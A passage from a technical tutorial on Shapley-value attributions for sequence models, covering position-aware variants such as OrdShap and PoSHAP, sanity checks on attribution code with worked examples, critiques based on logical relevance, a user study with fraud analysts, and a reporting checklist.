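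To check the position importances, they moved the tokens with the steepest slopes towards the end if the slope was positive and towards the beginning if it was negative. If the slopes are right, the probability of the originally predicted class should rise. They repeated the test with credits from six other sources, one of which was random numbers. The table gives the area under the curve of this probability as more tokens are moved.

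| Model | OrdShap | Best other | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Film reviews | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The slopes clearly carry information about where tokens should go, especially for eICU. But the comparison is unfair, since none of the other credits is designed to indicate which direction a token should move. The random numbers lie between 0 and 1, so they always move tokens towards the end. Random directions would have been a better baseline. For film reviews the probability hardly changed, which suggests that the classifier's output depends little on the order of sentences.

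A second test, of the value importances, kept only the symbols with the most credit (inclusion) or masked them (exclusion), shuffled the result, and measured how often the model still made its original prediction. OrdShap had the highest inclusion score in all five cases, but by at most 0.007, with standard errors of about 0.01. On exclusion, where lower is better, it scored best in four of the five. Its largest lead was for length of stay in eICU, at 0.573 against 0.614. KernelSHAP did better on film reviews, at 0.766 against OrdShap's 0.779. Because the test shuffles the symbols, it favours a method that averages over shuffles, so these small leads are weak evidence for using value importances on inputs in their normal order.

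In the patient record mentioned earlier, KernelSHAP gave a large credit to a bedside glucose test. OrdShap attributed most of the test's importance to its position, with a later test predicting a longer stay. Hill and colleagues find this plausible because the test is routine and reveals little about a patient's condition.

Value importance still includes the average effect of position. In an artificial test with ten positions, token B contributed 0.1ℓ² at position ℓ, and token C contributed 2 at every position. If masked tokens count as zero, B has a value importance of 3.85 and a slope of 1.1, while C has a value importance of 2 and a slope of 0. B therefore has the larger value importance, even though its contribution depends entirely on its position.

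### Averaging over a data set instead

With many sequences, one can compare the same symbol at different positions without rearranging any of them. Dickinson and Meyer (2022) did this for peptides (short chains of amino acids) in *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models*. They computed KernelSHAP credits for every peptide in a test set, then averaged the credits for each amino acid at each of up to ten positions.

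For the model that detects 11, PoSHAP averages over all eight strings of length 3, with 000 as the reference, and gives a 1 credits of 16/96, 40/96 and 16/96 at the first, second and third positions. OrdShap gave each 1 in 110 credits of 24/96, 48/96 and 24/96 at those positions. Both methods give a 1 the most credit in the middle, but PoSHAP's credits describe a 1 in a typical string, while OrdShap's describe a particular 1 among the other symbols of its own input.

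PoSHAP avoids reordered inputs, but its averages depend on which symbols occur together in the data. If the data contained only 110 and 001, a 1 would get an average of 1/2 at each of the first two positions and 0 at the third. The third position would look worthless only because a 1 there never has another 1 next to it in the data.

One of Dickinson and Meyer's models predicts how strongly peptides bind to an immune protein of rhesus macaques. The average credits were high for serine or threonine at position 2 and proline at position 3, in agreement with earlier experiments. They were also high for serine and threonine at position 1, but the peptides with the highest predicted binding began with leucine or phenylalanine, followed by serine or threonine. Dickinson and Meyer found such combinations by splitting the credits according to the neighbouring amino acid.

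The references are a weak point. They are 100 weighted cluster averages of training peptides, with each amino acid coded as an integer. Averaging the amino acids coded 2 and 4 therefore gives the one coded 3, which may resemble neither.

A positional average can also depend on which negative examples the model was trained on. *Optimizing genomic language models for promoter prediction* studies classifiers that detect promoters, the DNA regions where the reading of a gene starts. For each classifier, it averages SHAP values by position over the 100 promoters with the highest scores. A peak appeared about 90 letters after the start of the gene when the negative examples were shuffled promoters, but not when they were random stretches of other DNA.

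In a transformer, position can be a separate player in the Shapley game. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and add a vector to each patch to mark its place. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) presents Position-SHAP, which removes these vectors by shuffling them. It then reports the vectors' share of the total credit given to the vectors and the image. This share measures how much a model relies on position overall, but not which patch is in a good or bad place.

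### When reordering makes sense

The obvious objection to OrdShap is that many of the rearranged inputs could never occur. A shuffled hospital record may list a drug's side effects before the drug, and a shuffled sentence may be gibberish or mean something else. The model's output on such inputs may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones, and masking makes the inputs differ even more from the training data.

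Hill and colleagues describe an extension for records grouped into visits. It treats the tokens within a visit as unordered and gives the matrix one column per visit. This makes the positions more meaningful, but the formula still averages over all arrangements, including those that move tokens between visits.

A more direct remedy is to average only over arrangements that could occur. Each arrangement defines an ordinary game, so by linearity the averaged credits are the Shapley values of the averaged game. They add up to the average output over the permitted arrangements minus the output with everything replaced. The matrix will have no entry where a symbol can never occur, and the exact link to the Sanchez–Bergantiños value no longer holds.

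Separating a symbol's value from its place is most useful when the order is arbitrary, as with documents pasted into a prompt or blood tests that share a time stamp. If the model's output then changes steeply with position, this points to a defect in the model. When the order has meaning, the change describes how the model responds to position, not what would happen if the real events were reordered. For example, a model may predict a longer hospital stay when a glucose test appears later in the record, but delaying the test would not necessarily lengthen the stay.

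Before computing any of this, an analyst can run the model on a few dozen plausible rearrangements of the complete input. If the output barely changes, as with the film reviews, ordinary credits are probably enough.

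## Checking and reporting an attribution

A program can return plausible credits even if it reads the reference backwards or uses the wrong weights. The checks below start with easy tests of the computation and move to harder questions about what conclusions the credits support.

### 1. Do the credits add up?

The credits should sum to the model's output on the input minus its output on the reference. With random references, the second term is the model's average output over the reference distribution, which can be estimated from a fresh sample. For the model that looks for 11 and the two-state HMM, that average is 13/32, and 100 fresh strings estimate it with a standard error of about 0.05. A gap of 0.03 is therefore within sampling error, but a gap of 0.3 means there is a bug.

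When the attributions don't add up to the expected total, the size of the gap often points to the cause. If the gap equals the model's output on the reference, someone forgot to subtract that output. If the sum matches a difference in log-odds, the program explained the log-odds instead of the quantity in the report. If the sum changes between runs with a fixed reference, the model's output is probably random.

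Passing the sum check proves little, because permutation sampling and KernelSHAP force the sum to match. Sarpong and Commey note that such methods pass trivially. An attribution that gave every position of the string 110 a credit of 32/96 would also pass with the reference 000.

### 2. Does an ignored position get zero?

One way to test this is to append one symbol to the input and a different one to the reference, then wrap the model in a function that drops the last symbol before each call. The model cannot read the extra position, so with a single reference or interventional replacements, its Shapley value must be zero. Permutation sampling should return exactly zero, while KernelSHAP may return a small value that shrinks as the number of sampled coalitions grows.

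A clearly nonzero credit has two likely causes. The program may draw a new reference between the run with the symbol and the run without it, or it may delete symbols instead of replacing them, in which case the wrapper sometimes drops a real symbol.

With conditional replacements, an attribution of zero can be an error. In the earlier example with two symbols from the HMM, the symbol that the model never reads should get 1/16. A zero there would mean that the replacements don't depend on the kept symbols.

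Sarpong and Commey recommend a related test, which is to give the model random weights and see whether the credits change substantially. A second network that predicts credits directly from the input will fail this test until someone retrains it, because it keeps returning the old model's credits.

### 3. Does the program recover known values?

One way to test an attribution program is to replace the model with the automaton that detects 11, leave the rest of the program unchanged, and explain the string 110. The reference 001 is a better first test than 000 because its credits, 32/96, 80/96 and −16/96, all differ. A program that numbers the positions from the wrong end returns −16/96, 80/96 and 32/96.

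With random references, it helps to check the position where the likely mistakes produce the most different credits. Position 3 should get −6/96 with interventional replacements from the two-state HMM and −14/96 with conditional ones. A thousand random orders with fresh references give the interventional credit a standard error of about 0.008, small enough to tell the two apart easily. Position 1 makes it hard to tell whether the program uses the HMM or uniform bits, because its credits are 27/96 and 28/96, and separating them by three standard errors would take about 17,000 orders.

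The two-state HMM also can't reveal the easy mistake of failing to advance the generator at kept positions, because its state never changes. A chain that alternates between 0 and 1 does reveal it. The chain produces 010 and 101 with equal probability, and the correct interventional credits are 48/96, 48/96 and 0. If the chain doesn't advance at kept positions, the program returns 40/96, 64/96 and −8/96. The credits sum to 1 in both cases, so the first check doesn't detect the error.

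A useful next test is a random automaton on a string of ten symbols, because the program's credits can be checked against credits computed from all 1,024 coalitions.

### 4. Do signs and ranks survive a change of reference?

The table collects the credits for 110 under the references and variants discussed so far, over 96.

| Replacements | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
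| 000 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 96 |
| 001 | 32 | 80 | −16 | 96 |
| 010 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 011 | 48 | 0 | −48 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| 101 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset 000, 001, 011, 111 | 32 | 32 | −16 | 48 |
| Uniform bits | 28 | 40 | −8 | 60 |
| Two-state HMM, interventional | 27 | 36 | −6 | 57 |
| Two-state HMM, conditional | 31 | 40 | −14 | 57 |
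| Markov chain, interventional | 25.5 | 36.75 | −7.5 | 54.75 |
| Markov chain, conditional | 24.75 | 42 | −12 | 54.75 |
| Deleting symbols | 48 | 48 | 0 | 96 |
| 000, averaged over arrangements | 32 | 32 | 0 | 64 |

(The Markov chain repeats the previous bit with probability 5/8.)

Neither 1 gets negative credit in any row, and the 0 never gets positive credit. The order of the two 1s varies. The middle 1 gets more credit in eight rows, the first gets more in two, and they tie in six. An analyst could safely report that both 1s support the output and the 0 doesn't, but would need to state the reference when claiming that the middle 1 matters more.

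The rows are answers to different questions, so some disagreement is expected. Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the reference as a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the reference or presents the result as the one true attribution. A change of sign between two references is more worrying when both are meant for the same question.

When two attributions disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same number for the same units, then comparing the references and value functions, and then measuring the sampling error against a run with a larger budget. Any disagreement that remains is real. They cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, but many such comparisons involve methods that compute different quantities.

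### 5. Do deletion and insertion curves support the ranking?

A deletion curve tracks the model's output as we replace the input's symbols one by one, from highest credit to lowest. An insertion curve tracks the output as we start from the reference and restore the symbols in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve should fall quickly and the insertion curve should rise quickly. A ranking fails the test if its curve is no better than that of a random order.

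The test also needs replacement symbols. For the string 110, the reference 010 gives all the credit to position 1, and the reference 100 gives it all to position 2. Suppose we test each ranking by replacing the symbol it ranks first. If the replacements come from 010, replacing position 1 lowers the output to 0 and replacing position 2 changes nothing. If they come from 100, the results are reversed. Each ranking does better on the test that uses its own reference, so neither result is evidence that one reference is better.

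The same thing happens in published comparisons, as in the dispute over input marginalization between Kim and colleagues and Pham and colleagues. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared four methods that score the passages in a language model's prompt, using three models and three datasets. AttriBoT, which approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time, scored best in six of the nine comparisons when the test removed the top passage and measured the fall in log-probability. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of random removals, scored best in all nine when the test measured how well the scores predict those effects.

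Which method scores better on a deletion curve, where a smaller area is better, can also depend on the quantity plotted on the vertical axis. On 50 images, Yeh and colleagues found an area of 0.504 for baseline Shapley values and 0.549 for their own variant, which weights outputs by the probability of the input. When the curve tracked the output multiplied by that probability, their variant scored better, with 0.207 against 0.27.

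A curve is more convincing if it holds up with a kind of replacement that the attribution method did not use. Testing with planted rules avoids this overlap between the method and the check. Sarpong and Commey describe a test in which researchers insert a word that reveals the label into the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top.

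### Can irrelevant symbols get credit?

An attribution can pass all five checks and still mislead a reader who misunderstands what credit means. The best-known objection of this kind began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and uses a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any feature is removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

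Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give an example. A classifier reads two bits and returns class 0 for 00, class 4 for 01, and class 3 for both 10 and 11. For the input 11, the first bit alone guarantees class 3, so the second bit is irrelevant. When bits outside the coalition are replaced uniformly at random, the coalition values are as follows.

| Pattern | Average output |
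|---|---|
| ## | 2.5 |
| 1# | 3 |
| #1 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 3 |

The first bit, which is the relevant feature, raises the average by 0.5 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.5 if it is added second, so its credit is 0. The second bit is irrelevant but gets all the credit, 1/2.

This example has an easy reply. The numbers 0, 3 and 4 are names of classes, and averaging them makes no sense. If we explain whether the class is 3, the outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the credits are 1/2 and 0, as they should be. (If the outputs are real quantities, such as prices, the original credits are a fair account of why the output exceeds the average of 2.5.)

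The answer is different for models that return only 0 or 1. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree that returns 1 if the first of four bits is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. For the input 0000 it returns 0. Because the last three bits are all 0, the output would be 0 whatever the first bit was, so the first bit is irrelevant. Yet its credit is 0.17, which is larger in absolute size than the −0.12 that each of the other bits gets.

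The signs of the credits explain much of this result. A positive credit counts towards an output of 1, and the model can return 1 only if the first bit is 0. The three relevant bits have negative credits, which account for the low output. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the first bit plays no part in either keeping or changing the prediction. They also examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four bits and found that in about 12% of them, some input has an irrelevant bit with a larger credit than a relevant bit of the same sign, so signs don't always help.

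Counting functions overstates how often the problem occurs, because a function is counted even if the problem occurs on only one of its sixteen inputs. An irrelevant bit outranks a relevant one on at least one input in 62% of the functions, but in only about 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant bit has the largest credit in 0.16% of the pairs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of variables, but leaves open which kinds of function produce them.

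Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that relevance and credit measure different things. They reply that an irrelevant feature should count as unimportant, and prove that the smallest changes that alter a prediction never involve an irrelevant feature. This is a good reason to avoid Shapley values when the question is which symbols guarantee an output or which edits would change it. It doesn't show that the credits are wrong about what they are defined to measure. In the running example, the 0 in 110 is logically irrelevant, yet its credit of −8/96 with uniform bits correctly reflects that a 0 there makes 11 less likely when the other symbols are unknown. Relevance is also less practical for text, because a guarantee must hold for every possible replacement, including gibberish, so a sufficient set may have to contain most of the words.

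### Repeated and already known text

Redundant symbols share credit. If ten passages in a prompt state the same fact and any one of them is enough to produce the effect, each gets a tenth of the credit, and all ten may rank below a less important passage that appears once. An analyst who notices the duplicates can solve this by treating them as a single unit.

Information that a language model learned in training can act as another copy of what is in the input, and this copy can't be removed. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage about a function in the programming library pandas. The passage supports the answer, but the model can answer without it, so removing it changes little and its score is low.

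To test this, they fine-tuned three language models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then gave them 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from texts outside it. The attribution methods ranked the passages differently before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56. The scores also gave almost no indication of which passages came from the training texts, with an accuracy of at most 0.52 when guessing would give 0.5. (That second test depends partly on the rules that Trinh and colleagues devised for turning scores into guesses.)

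They call the low scores unfaithful, which seems too harsh. A low score is correct in the sense that the passage did not influence this model's answer, but it would be a mistake to discard the passage as evidence for the answer. The first check can reveal such cases. If the model assigns the answer a probability of 0.95 with the passages and 0.93 without them, the credits sum to only 0.02 and can't show which passage supports the answer.

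### Do the credits help people decide?

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight Shapley variants with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews using four public datasets and one dataset of real card payments. Each review showed a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four largest credits. Participants judged whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The layout never changed, and participants did not know which variant they saw.

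| Variant | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero reference | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average reference | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Interventional | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| References with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

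The numbers are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same odds as with no explanation, and for clarity, 1 is the average over all variants.

No variant reliably changed accuracy, but several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk that explanations encourage people to trust the model too much. Standard metrics did not predict which variants people found clear. The all-zero reference had the best deletion score, but people found it the least clear, and the variant with the best insertion score was among the most confusing.

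The study does not rule out moderate effects on accuracy, since the 95% interval for the all-zero reference runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. The study also used a neural network to compute the credits fast enough, and the network's top feature matched that of a careful KernelSHAP calculation only 63% of the time for conditional credits and 53% for counterfactual ones. These two variants raised confidence most, so the approximation may explain part of that effect. All the data were tables, and the results may not apply to text.

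### What a report must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items. Three define the question: the model and the number being explained, the units and any processing before display, and the reference. Four describe the method: the value function, the sampling of coalitions, the axioms that hold, and the approximation error with its random seeds. The last three cover evidence: a test with random weights or labels, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

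Their worked example for a credit-risk model fits in a paragraph, and it usefully warns that two features, income and the ratio of debt to income, have a correlation of 0.71. It also contains a slip that is easy to make. It reports no sampling error because the algorithm is exact, although the references are a sample of 1,000 records. The checklist doesn't ask for the output on the reference either, which readers need to interpret the sum. For a sequence model, a report should state at least:

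- the model and its version, the exact number explained, and how many outputs were averaged if they are random;
- the units, any symbols that always stay, and whether removal means deleting, replacing or blocking attention;
- the reference string in full, or the distribution and how it was fitted, with the model's output or average output on it;
- whether the replacements depend on the kept symbols;
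- the estimator, the number of coalitions or orders, the number of references, and a standard error for each credit;
- the results of the five checks, including the replacements used for any deletion curve;
- the other references tried, and which signs and ranks changed;
- any duplicated passages, and the model's answer without the context.
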